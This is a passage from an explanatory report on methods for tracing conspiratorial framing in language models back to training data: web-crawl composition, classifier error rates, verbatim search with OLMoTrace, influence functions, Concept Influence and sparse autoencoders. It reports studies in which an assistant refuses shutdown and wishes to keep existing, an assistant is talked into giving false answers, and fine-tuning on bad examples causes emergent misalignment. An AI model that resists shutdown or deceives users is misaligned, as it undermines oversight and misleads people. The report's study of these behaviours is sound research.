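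DFRLab also concludes that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That seems overconfident, because forty thousand pages is 0.002% of a single crawl and many of them may be filtered out. The prediction is more believable for obscure subjects that few other sites cover. These data voids also let Pravda pages into search results.

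### Publishers that block crawlers

The mix of sources also depends on which sites allow crawlers. Site owners can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but tests in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these restrictions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files from 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets with high factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low factual reporting. Politically neutral outlets blocked it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

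*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found a similar gap in a slightly different sample. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that outlets with high factual reporting supplied 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. Over the same period, the share from "hyperpartisan" sites, whose links were shared on Twitter mostly by members of one US party, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. This second share is presumably of the text from sites with a known partisan audience, not of all FineWeb. Both changes are in the expected direction, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that the blocks caused them.

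The studies show that the supply of careful news in public crawls is shrinking, but neither tested whether models trained on the newer crawls are more conspiratorial. There are other reasons not to make too much of the decline. Blocking Common Crawl does not remove the copies it has already collected, and over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens from before 2024 come from domains that now block it. Some large publishers that block other AI companies, including the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, give OpenAI access under licensing deals. FineWeb's text also became slightly more educational over the years by Hugging Face's own measure. Finally, partisan or careless sites are not necessarily conspiratorial.

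### Counting conspiratorial text

Researchers who want a number for conspiratorial text have three main ways to get one.

| Method | How it works | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain list | Counts every page from sites rated as conspiratorial | A recipe or weather report on a listed site | A conspiratorial post on an ordinary blog platform |
| Keywords | Counts pages with terms such as "chemtrails" | An article that debunks chemtrails | A new theory, or one with no special vocabulary |
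| Trained classifier | Learns from examples that people have labeled | Angry criticism, sarcasm | Theories unlike the examples |

Domain lists take little work to use and are easy to reapply, but they depend on someone else's ratings. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their 710 misinformation sites from Media Bias/Fact Check. They combined its "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience" category with a broader one for questionable sources, so their list covers much more than conspiracy theories. Keywords work best for a single movement. Kim and Kim's study of QAnon on Facebook used 14 core terms, such as "qarmy", and 40 looser ones.

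For *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale*, Diab, Nefriana and Lin (2024) asked trained readers to label 750 posts from three conspiracy forums on Reddit. A post counted as conspiratorial only if it put forward a known conspiracy theory or a secret plan and showed some support for it. Only 33% of the posts qualified, so treating every post as conspiratorial would have given about three times the true count. The rest included genuine questions, complaints and mockery.

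The study's best purpose-built classifier found 73.8% of the conspiratorial posts, and 70% of the posts it flagged were in fact conspiratorial. GPT-3.5 did about as well with a simple instruction. The classifier wrongly flagged a post that insulted both QAnon supporters and Biden supporters, apparently because the post mentioned QAnon, and it missed a newer story about vaccines altering human genes. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged an attack on scientific peer review and classified a sarcastic proposal to humour Trump's supporters as a sincere belief.

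Web corpora also contain pages that repeat conspiracy theories without promoting them. A debunking article has to state the theory it refutes, often in the believers' own words. A news report on a trial may quote at length a defendant's claims about a secret cabal. A thriller can have every trait on the CONSPIR checklist and still be presented as fiction. Whether to count these pages depends on the purpose. Researchers measuring how much the web promotes conspiracy theories should leave them out, but those studying where a model learned to write in that style have reason to keep the thrillers and quotations, because the model learned from those too. The audits so far have mostly counted sites, which reveals little about the style.

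### Why rare text is hard to count

Even a good classifier gives misleading totals when what it looks for is rare. In a made-up example, 0.5% of a million web pages are conspiratorial, and a classifier catches 90% of them (its recall) but wrongly flags 5% of the other pages (its false-positive rate).

- The million pages include 5,000 conspiratorial ones, and the classifier flags 4,500.
- The other 995,000 pages produce 49,750 false alarms.
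- In total it flags 54,250 pages, of which 4,500, or about 8%, are conspiratorial.

Someone who reported the raw count would say that 5.4% of the corpus is conspiratorial, nearly eleven times the truth. If the error rates are known, a simple correction recovers the real share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (5.425% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 0.5%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the auditor estimated that rate at 4.5% instead of 5%, the formula would give 1.1%, more than double the true value.

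The Reddit classifier's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of ordinary posts. If it had the same error rates on a corpus where 0.5% of documents were conspiratorial, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. It might do better on the open web, where many pages are shop listings or sports results that are hard to mistake for conspiracy theories. Its accuracy there would have to be measured on web pages, not assumed from its scores on Reddit posts.

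The most reliable remedy is for people to read a random sample of the flagged pages and work out what share were flagged correctly. Finding the conspiratorial pages the classifier missed is much more tedious. In the example, there are 500 among some 946,000 unflagged pages, so a reader would have to go through about 1,900 pages to find one. Lowering the false-positive rate also helps: at 0.1%, 82% of the flagged pages would be conspiratorial.

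### Searching a corpus for an answer's words

Counting shows how much conspiratorial text a corpus contains, but it does not connect that text to any particular answer. OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds passages in the training data that match parts of it word for word. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it to search all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data in a few seconds.

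The speed comes from an index called infini-gram, which is a suffix array. It stores the position of every token in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all occurrences of "boilers don't just crack" sit side by side. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, keeps the half where the phrase would belong, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough for trillions of tokens. If the phrase does not occur, the search ends between two neighbouring positions, and the text at one of them starts with the longest opening part of the phrase found anywhere in the corpus. A single search can therefore find the longest match from any given starting point.

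According to *Infini-gram* (2024), the text and its index take up seven bytes of disk space per token, which comes to about 32 terabytes for the OLMo data.

OLMoTrace then works in five steps:

1. **Find the longest matches.** From each position in the answer, it finds the longest span that appears word for word in the training data. Spans can't run past the end of a sentence or start or stop in the middle of a word. It drops any span that lies inside a longer one.
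2. **Keep the unusual ones.** It multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in a test, gets 23 spans.
3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each span. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping spans, and it combines snippets that come from the same document.
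5. **Rank.** It sorts the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer as a whole.

The second step favours rare words as well as length. Take the invented answer about the closed swimming pool, and suppose that "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, while "boiler" and "cracked" each make up one in a million. Multiplying these frequencies gives 5 in 100 trillion for "the boiler cracked". A longer phrase such as "in the same week" might come to around 2 in 10 billion, because all its words are common. The tool would prefer "the boiler cracked" because its product is lower. When Liu and colleagues ranked spans by length alone, the documents they got were less relevant.

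A filter that favours rare words is poorly suited to tracing conspiratorial framing, because much of the style is in ordinary phrases such as "how far they will go", "don't just happen" and "the people who point this out". The filter will tend to miss these phrases and keep the names and objects.

### Ranking by keywords and by meaning

OLMoTrace ranks its documents with BM25, a standard formula from search engines. Each word of the query adds to a document's score:

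score = sum over query words of: rarity × *f*(*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × length ÷ average length))

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in the document, and rarity is higher for words that appear in fewer documents. The setting *k*, often about 1.5, limits how much repetition raises the score. In a document of average length, ten mentions of "boiler" count only a little over twice as much as one. The setting *b* keeps long documents from ranking higher just because they contain more words.

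In OLMoTrace, BM25 ranks only documents that already share an exact phrase with the answer. GPT-4o judged the top document relevant in 63% of 98 test conversations, and a person who had rated an earlier version gave it similar marks. In the other 37%, the top document was about something broader or different.

Researchers can also run BM25 over a whole corpus to find pages that share an answer's rare words, even if they share none of its phrases. For the pool answer, it would probably return local news about councils, boilers and developers. A page that makes the same kind of argument about a bank or a vaccine would rank low because it shares few of the answer's rare words.

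Embedding search tries to match meaning instead of words. A model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings are close together, and the search returns the passages nearest to the chatbot's answer. It can find a paraphrase that an exact search would miss. But nearness usually reflects the topic more than the writer's attitude, so an article promoting chemtrails may be close to one debunking them. Embedding search also needs a lot of storage. With 1,000 numbers for each of the 3.2 billion documents behind an OLMo model, the lists alone would fill about 13 terabytes, and long documents would need several lists each.

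A researcher interested in style could remove the topic and give the embedding model only the argument, in which an expert confirms an official explanation and the confirmation is taken as proof of a cover-up. This search might find the vaccine page, but it would also find thrillers, debunkings and a lot of honest investigative journalism.

### Why a match does not prove the cause

Stock phrases like "follow the money" appear on thousands of pages, and OLMoTrace shows ten at random for any span of the output it keeps. A user who sees a conspiracy site among the ten may think the tool found the source, although another random draw might have included a film review instead. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as support for it.

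The problem is smaller when the match is long and unusual. If a 60-word passage appears in only one document, that is strong evidence that the model learned it there or from a copy that was not collected. Such matches are rare for answers that require judgement. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little copying. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are presumably very short, which must account for some of the difference, but the copied phrases still do little to explain why the model judged as it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of ways to study models' inner workings, likewise concludes that verbatim matching finds memorised facts well but cannot explain how a model combined several sources.

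Finding no match does not rule out a source in the corpus either, because light rewording is enough to hide one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this for computer code. Renaming the variables in a snippet broke its long matches into short ones that many files shared, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. A method that compares overlapping fingerprints did much better on longer snippets. The problem is probably worse for prose, which a model can reword far more freely than code. Text that Levy and colleagues call generalised has no exact match by definition.

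Matches would be more informative with a baseline for comparison. A researcher could collect an OLMo model's conspiratorial and plain answers to the same questions, then check whether the conspiratorial ones match conspiracy sites more often. Articles that people wrote after the corpus was finished would give another baseline, since they will share many phrases with the web even though the model didn't produce them. A clear difference would be a good reason to suspect the conspiracy sites, but proving their influence would require training a model without them.

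It also helps to check which training stage a match comes from. OLMoTrace searches post-training data as well as pretraining data, and in one example it traced a line of arithmetic to the post-training data. For the largest OLMo model it covers, the post-training data has 1.6 billion tokens and the pretraining data has 4.6 trillion, so a chance match is much more likely to fall in pretraining. A cluster of suspicious phrases in the post-training data would deserve a closer look.

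### Which models have open corpora

All of this requires the training data, and few developers publish it. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, list the main exceptions as of January 2026:

- **OLMo**, from the Allen Institute for AI.
- **Pythia**, 16 models from the non-profit EleutherAI. They all learned from the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI released copies saved at many points during training. Copyright problems have since led it to stop offering the corpus, the Pile, for direct download.
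- **K2 and Crystal**, from the group LLM360.
- **Apertus**, from the Swiss National AI Initiative.
- **Zamba and BlackMamba**, from the company Zyphra.

Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss are free to download, but their training data is secret, as is the data behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. For all these models, outsiders can test for memorised passages, as DFRLab did, or search a proxy corpus such as FineWeb. A proxy is reasonable for estimating how common a theory is on the web, but much less useful for tracing an answer, because the developer may have filtered out the matching page or trained on a licensed book that no crawler reached.

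## Estimating the influence of training examples with gradients

Influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s, estimate how a training page affected a model without retraining it. Text matching can't show this effect, and retraining the model without each suspect page in turn would take far too much compute.

### From deleting a document to a formula

A language model's *loss* on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that comes next. *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on document *z* when the model's parameters are θ. Training on *n* documents adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over them.

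The leave-one-out question is how the model would change if developers removed *z* and trained it again. The derivation replaces removal with a small change ε in the weight of *z*:

θ(ε) = the parameters that minimise (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*zᵢ*, θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ)

When ε is zero, this is ordinary training. When ε is −1/*n*, document *z* drops out completely.

A gradient (written ∇) is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast a quantity changes as that parameter increases. At the lowest average loss, the gradients of the documents' losses add up to zero. Changing the weight of *z* makes the sum nonzero, and the parameters have to move to bring it back to zero. They move farther in directions where the average loss curves less. The Hessian, *H*, is a table that records this curvature, with a row and a column for every parameter. Solving for the movement gives −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) per unit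 of ε.

Now let *f* be whatever the researcher wants to explain. Setting ε to −1/*n* gives the estimate:

change in *f* after removing *z* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

The query gradient ∇*f* measures how strongly each parameter affects *f*, which is usually the loss on one particular answer. The training gradient ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the document *z* pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian *H*⁻¹ converts that push into a change in their values. When *f* is the loss on an answer, a positive result means that the answer would be less likely without *z*, so *z* supported it.

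### An example with two parameters

Suppose a toy model scores how conspiratorial a text sounds from the number of words about secrecy (*s*) and the number of mentions of powerful people (*p*). Its score is *a* × *s* + *b* × *p*, where *a* and *b* are the parameters. The training data are three texts with human ratings, and the loss is half the squared error. The best fit is *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.

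| Text | *s* | *p* | Human rating | Model's score | Error | Gradient: error × (*s*, *p*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | (1, 0) |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | (0, 1) |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

A new text has *s* = 2 and *p* = 1, so the model scores it 3. To find how each training text affected that score:

1. The query gradient is (2, 1), because the score is 2*a* + *b*.
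2. The Hessian has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).
3. Multiplying the inverse by the query gradient gives (3, 0).
4. Multiplying (3, 0) by each text's gradient, adding up and dividing by 3 gives the estimates below.

| Text removed | Estimated change in score | Estimate without the Hessian | Actual change after refitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1 | +0.67 | +3 |
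| B | 0 | +0.33 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The estimates have the right signs and ranking, but they are a third of the true size. The formula is accurate for tiny changes, and deleting one of three texts is a large change. This error mostly disappears in a corpus of millions of documents.

Removing text B lowers *a* by 1 and raises *b* by 2. For this query the two effects cancel out, so B has no influence, but an estimate made without the Hessian would assign it some.

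### Approximations for large models

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which is too large to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways around this. All three shorten each gradient by randomly mixing its numbers into a much shorter list, which roughly preserves how well two gradients line up. They also scale the gradients to equal magnitude so that a few documents with huge gradients don't dominate.

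The simplest method, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and measures how closely the document's gradient matches the query's in direction. It takes very little compute, but it makes the kind of mistake shown for text B.

TrackStar replaces the Hessian with the covariance matrix of the shortened gradients, computed from both training documents and queries. It then gives less weight to directions that are strong in nearly every query. For example, if all the queries are questions followed by answers, their shared format should count for less.

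K-FAC approximates the real curvature most closely. It treats each layer of the model separately and assumes that the signals entering a layer are independent of the error signals coming back through it. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. Under K-FAC's assumption, two matrices of a million entries each can replace it. A refinement called EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the estimated strength of the curvature in each direction.

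### The first results from large models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to use influence functions on large language models. They applied EK-FAC to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. For most queries, they searched at least 10 million 512-token passages of pretraining text.

In one query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about subjects such as bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top two passages shared a theme with the answer but very little of its wording. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer asks its departing crew why they can't stay, and the second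 was about a man close to death in a desert.

In another query, which is closer to conspiratorial framing, a user talks the assistant into giving false answers, and it replies that Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada and has sold Vancouver to the Russians. For the largest model, the 50 most influential passages included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. Influence scores can therefore pick up text written in the same style about other subjects, which is necessary for tracing a style. But this was a single query, and no one checked the result by retraining the model without the satire.

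Individual passages also had little influence. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. In a check of eight queries on the largest model, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned each answer from many passages together. If conspiratorial framing works the same way, the source account could still be right about a group of documents, but a single page is unlikely to be responsible.

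They also found that a passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before the phrases related to the answer. A page that gives the villains' motive before it mentions the event might therefore show almost no influence on an answer that starts with the event and then gives the motive.

All these scores are for base models, but the answers came from a post-trained assistant. Grosse and colleagues say that the scores show how a response became part of the model's "initial repertoire", but not why the finished assistant gave it. The incentive account addresses the second question, so scores like these can't refute it.

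### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 questions of each kind.

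A document containing the answer was among the 500 most influential for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. The larger model's questions were more obscure, and the 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so a miss doesn't prove the method failed. The sample may have contained few or no documents with the answer.

By contrast, the top 500 documents contained the answer for 7.4% of the mathematical questions with the smaller model and for none with the larger. Instead, the top documents often showed how to solve that type of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, pages or code explaining the method appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, partly because the answers were formatted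 similarly, whereas documents that helped with one factual question were mostly of no use for another.

Conspiratorial framing may contain both factual and procedural knowledge. The lore of the Kennedy assassination is a collection of facts and claims, while treating an expert's denial as proof of a cover-up is more like a procedure. If conspiratorial answers rely on such a procedure, the same documents should have a similar influence on answers about a swimming pool, a bank and a vaccine. This would be a good test of whether the style has a common source, but we can't predict the outcome from the results for mathematics.

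### Testing the scores against a known source

In most studies, no one knows which documents really taught the model something, so the scores are hard to check. Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment in which the source is known:

1. Choose a property and separate every training sentence that has it from the rest of the corpus.
2. Train one model on everything and another on the corpus without those sentences.
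3. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong. The removed sentences probably taught the model these.
4. Compute influence scores for the full model and see whether the removed sentences come out on top.

They trained the two smallest GPT-2 designs from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. They tested four points of grammar, each with pairs of sentences that differ only in that point, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". In a separate test on facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, they also used a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

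The scores ranked sentences by *influence contrast*, a sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. Subtracting cancels whatever the two versions share. The table gives the results for the models trained on the most text. BM25 is the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents.

| Property | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy without the sentences | Share of top ten with the property, best influence method | BM25 |
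| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | About half | About equal |
| Words like "anymore" that need a "not" | 86.0% | 54.0% | About half | Lower |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, open corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

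Guessing would give 50% on grammar, so removing the sentences eliminated the model's knowledge of three of the four grammar points. Removing facts had a much smaller effect. The recovery figures for facts cover only the 52 facts in the open corpus and 261 in Wikipedia that passed the third step.

BM25 scores perfectly on "himself" because the word that separates the two versions is also the word that marks the property. A keyword search is hard to beat in such cases. BM25 should do much worse on conspiratorial framing, which has no marker word.

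Many of the sentences that counted as errors were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts, K-FAC's top ten sentences from Wikipedia were less impressive. Two-thirds of them mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both halves. Some were only fragments, such as a place and a date.

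K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was generally the weakest. For reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking sentences by their influence on the correct version alone, without contrasting it with the incorrect one, did not work well. Using a conspiratorial answer alone as the query may work just as poorly.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar difficulties. In two of them, BM25 beat influence-style methods at finding the sentences that support a fact. They also cite the 30–55% found by Ruis and colleagues. Sindlinger and colleagues' own experiment improves on these studies because it confirms what the removed sentences taught, but it used small models and trained each one only once. The grammar points they chose plausibly depend on particular sentences, whereas conspiratorial framing probably depends on a much looser mixture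 of texts, so the scores may well do worse on it.

### Using a concept as the query

An ordinary influence score is based on the loss on one exact answer, and every word of the answer adds to that loss. In the invented answer about the closed pool, "boiler", "council" and "developer" count as much as the phrases that present a repair as a plot, so news about boilers could easily rank highest.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the query. They choose a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, such as an SAE feature, and measure how strongly the model's activity points that way while it processes a text. The formula becomes:

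concept influence of *z* = ∇(strength of the concept) · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

The training gradient and the Hessian stay the same. The score now estimates how much a document strengthened the concept, whatever words the model uses to express it. This suits a diffuse style better, because many different wordings can express the same suspicion.

The main tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each made up of half normal examples and half bad ones, such as wrong medical advice. They scored every example for its influence on an "evil" trait, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the models. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence gave better results than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.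 Training on only the worst 10–20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset.

One of their examples involves conspiracy content. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon and remarks about identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence found examples about slavery, crime and conspiracy theories. However, the target was an "evil" character, and the examples came from fine-tuning data. The result shows that the model linked conspiracy theories with malice, but not which pretraining pages taught it to write like a conspiracy theorist.

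Concept Influence takes about as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the concept was 20 times faster. On a real set of assistant conversations, a model trained on the 5% that the shortcut selected followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and had a lower "evil" score (0.8 instead of 2.3 out of 100). The shortcut failed completely on some data far from the target behaviour, such as flawed mathematics solutions. It also doesn't estimate what would happen without the example, so it is more a search for similar material than a test of cause.

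Using Concept Influence to study conspiratorial framing first requires a direction that represents the framing. A direction found by comparing chemtrail pages with weather reports might instead represent aircraft or an angry tone, and the influence scores would then measure how training examples affect that rather than the framing.

### Unfinished training and the optimiser

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss. Developers stop training long before that, when the Hessian can still have flat or downward-curving directions that make its inverse meaningless. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a modified version of the curvature that always has an inverse. This slightly changes what the score estimates, which is now how the finished model would respond to extra weight on a document while staying close to its current parameters and predictions.

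They checked EK-FAC against that modified question because retraining would have taken too much compute. The check shows that the arithmetic is sound, but it can't establish whether a model that had never seen the document would behave differently, particularly if the document had helped the original model develop some ability early in training.

Some newer methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't need to assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with the real effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. Existing methods assumed a simpler update rule than AdamW, which developers normally use. Correcting this for GPT-2 raised the rank correlation with the real effect from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate (the size of each training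 step) tested. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate.

The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training. This is a problem for tracing anything to pretraining, which takes a very large number of steps.

The usual influence score also uses only the finished model, although different texts matter at different times in training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measured how far individual examples moved 18 versions of the open Pythia models towards their final parameters. Literature tended to matter more early on, and science and technology later. If models learn about hidden motives from novels early in training, a score based on the finished model could miss that influence. But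 the paper's measure covers the parameters as a whole, so it can't show when a model learned any particular habit.

### Chance, groups and samples

Training runs differ by chance, so a document may look influential in one run only because of where it fell in the training order. Most studies have scores from only a single run, and these are best treated as a rough guide.

Scores for single documents also don't add up to the effect of a group, since pages that repeat the same theory can each score low even if they matter together. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, describe a case where this kind of ranking failed. Researchers scored documents for their influence on toxic language in a small Pythia model. Removing the top-scoring 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half the corpus reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly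 worse at predicting ordinary text.

Part of the trouble was that common function words and odd tokens in harmless text had raised some documents' scores. When the researchers instead suppressed small clusters of influential tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. A conspiratorial style could likewise come from scattered sentences on otherwise ordinary pages, in which case ranking whole documents would be the wrong method.

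Computing power also limits the search. Ruis and colleagues note that ranking an entire corpus for one query takes about as much computing as pretraining, so researchers work with samples. A random 5 million of the 3.2 billion documents behind an OLMo model would include one or two pages from a conspiracy site with 1,000 pages. If the model had learned its style from that site, the study would almost certainly miss it. Filtering for likely pages first helps, but a keyword filter favours pages that share the answer's words. Sindlinger and colleagues used a better approach for facts, taking a random sample of the corpus and adding every sentence they had identified as relevant to the fact.

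### Choosing the method that gives the answer you want

Attribution methods often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words.

Agreement between families of methods was low, and rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth also tried to use one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Their predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods belonged to the same family. The study covered fine-tuning data. It did not test which method was right, so the methods may measure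 different things.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A company that wanted to blame a rival's website for its chatbot's conspiracy theories could start with a keyword method, which would probably rank the site highly if it used the same names and slogans as the chatbot. If that failed, the company could try eleven other methods and report only the one that implicated the site. A result is much more convincing if the researchers named their method before they saw any rankings, or if methods from different families agree.

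### How to study conspiratorial framing

No attribution study of conspiratorial framing appears to have been published. The closest result is the conspiracy theory feature that Kowal and colleagues found while looking for something else. A proper study would need contrast pairs, meaning two texts on the same topic and with the same facts but different framing. A third version helps to separate conspiratorial framing from plain hostility. Here is an invented set:

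| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | The council says the boiler cracked. A developer offered to buy the land that week. An outside engineer has confirmed the crack. |
| Conspiratorial | The council says the boiler cracked. In the very week a developer offered to buy the land! They even got an outside engineer to "confirm" the crack. |
| Angry | The council let the boiler crack. A developer offered to buy the land that week. It took an outside engineer to confirm what years of neglect had done. |

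For each document, the researchers would subtract its influence on the plain version from its influence on the conspiratorial one. Both versions mention the boiler, the developer and the engineer, so the influence related to those details should largely cancel out. If a document also has more influence on the angry version than on the plain one, the model may have learned from it to complain about councils. The interesting documents are those with more influence on the conspiratorial version than on either of the others.

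One set could easily turn on an exclamation mark, so the study would need hundreds, with similar lengths and varied wording. The topics should include famous theories as well as events like the pool closure that have none. The rest of the study could follow these steps:

1. Use a model with an open corpus, and draw a random sample of documents from it.
2. Add groups of documents chosen in advance, such as conspiracy sites, thrillers, debunking articles and investigative journalism.
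3. Compute the contrasts with at least two influence methods and with BM25, all named beforehand.
4. Check whether the same documents score highly across unrelated topics.
5. Retrain small models several times without the top-scoring group, and several times without an equal amount of other text.

The source account would gain support if a small group of conspiracy pages scored highly on every topic, including the pool, and if removing them made the framing less likely. If the influence were spread across thrillers, journalism and ordinary argument, the framing would look more like a general skill. That would fit the incentive account, but it would not show that any reward had elicited the skill. Example answers from SFT could be scored the same way. Reinforcement learning is harder to include because the model writes its own training text during training.

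Many universities could afford a small version of this study. The experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues took 1,730 hours of computing on single graphics chips, including failed runs. The small models in such a study would write clumsily, but this wouldn't matter because the researchers would only need to compare the probabilities that the models give to the different versions.

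## Tracing the model's internal features to web documents

Influence functions, including Concept Influence, score documents using gradients. Another approach finds a feature inside the model that changes how it responds, then searches the web for the pages that activate it most. The studies closest to conspiratorial framing are about emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code.

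### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, called its activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A single number is usually hard to interpret because it varies with many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that converts this list into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero. One SAE for Llama has about 131,000 features, with around 64 nonzero at a time.

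*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations. In slightly simplified notation:

features = ReLU(*W*₁ × activation + *b*₁)

reconstruction = *W*₂ × features + *b*₂

loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the features

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimize the loss. The first term of the loss makes the features preserve the information in the activation, the second keeps most features at zero, and λ balances the two. Each column of *W*₂ is one feature's direction in the model's activation space.

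The SAE doesn't label its features. People, or another language model, read the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it represents.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an SAE can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. Distrust of officials and talk of hidden motives often appear in the same texts, so an SAE might merge them. Features can also differ between training runs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a single direction accounts for most of the variation in activity. On average, 47 of an SAE's 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Removing that direction before training largely fixed the problem.

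### Steering a model with a feature

A feature can be active in harmful answers without helping to cause them. To find out, researchers *steer* the model by adding the feature's direction to the activation at every token:

new activation = activation + α × direction

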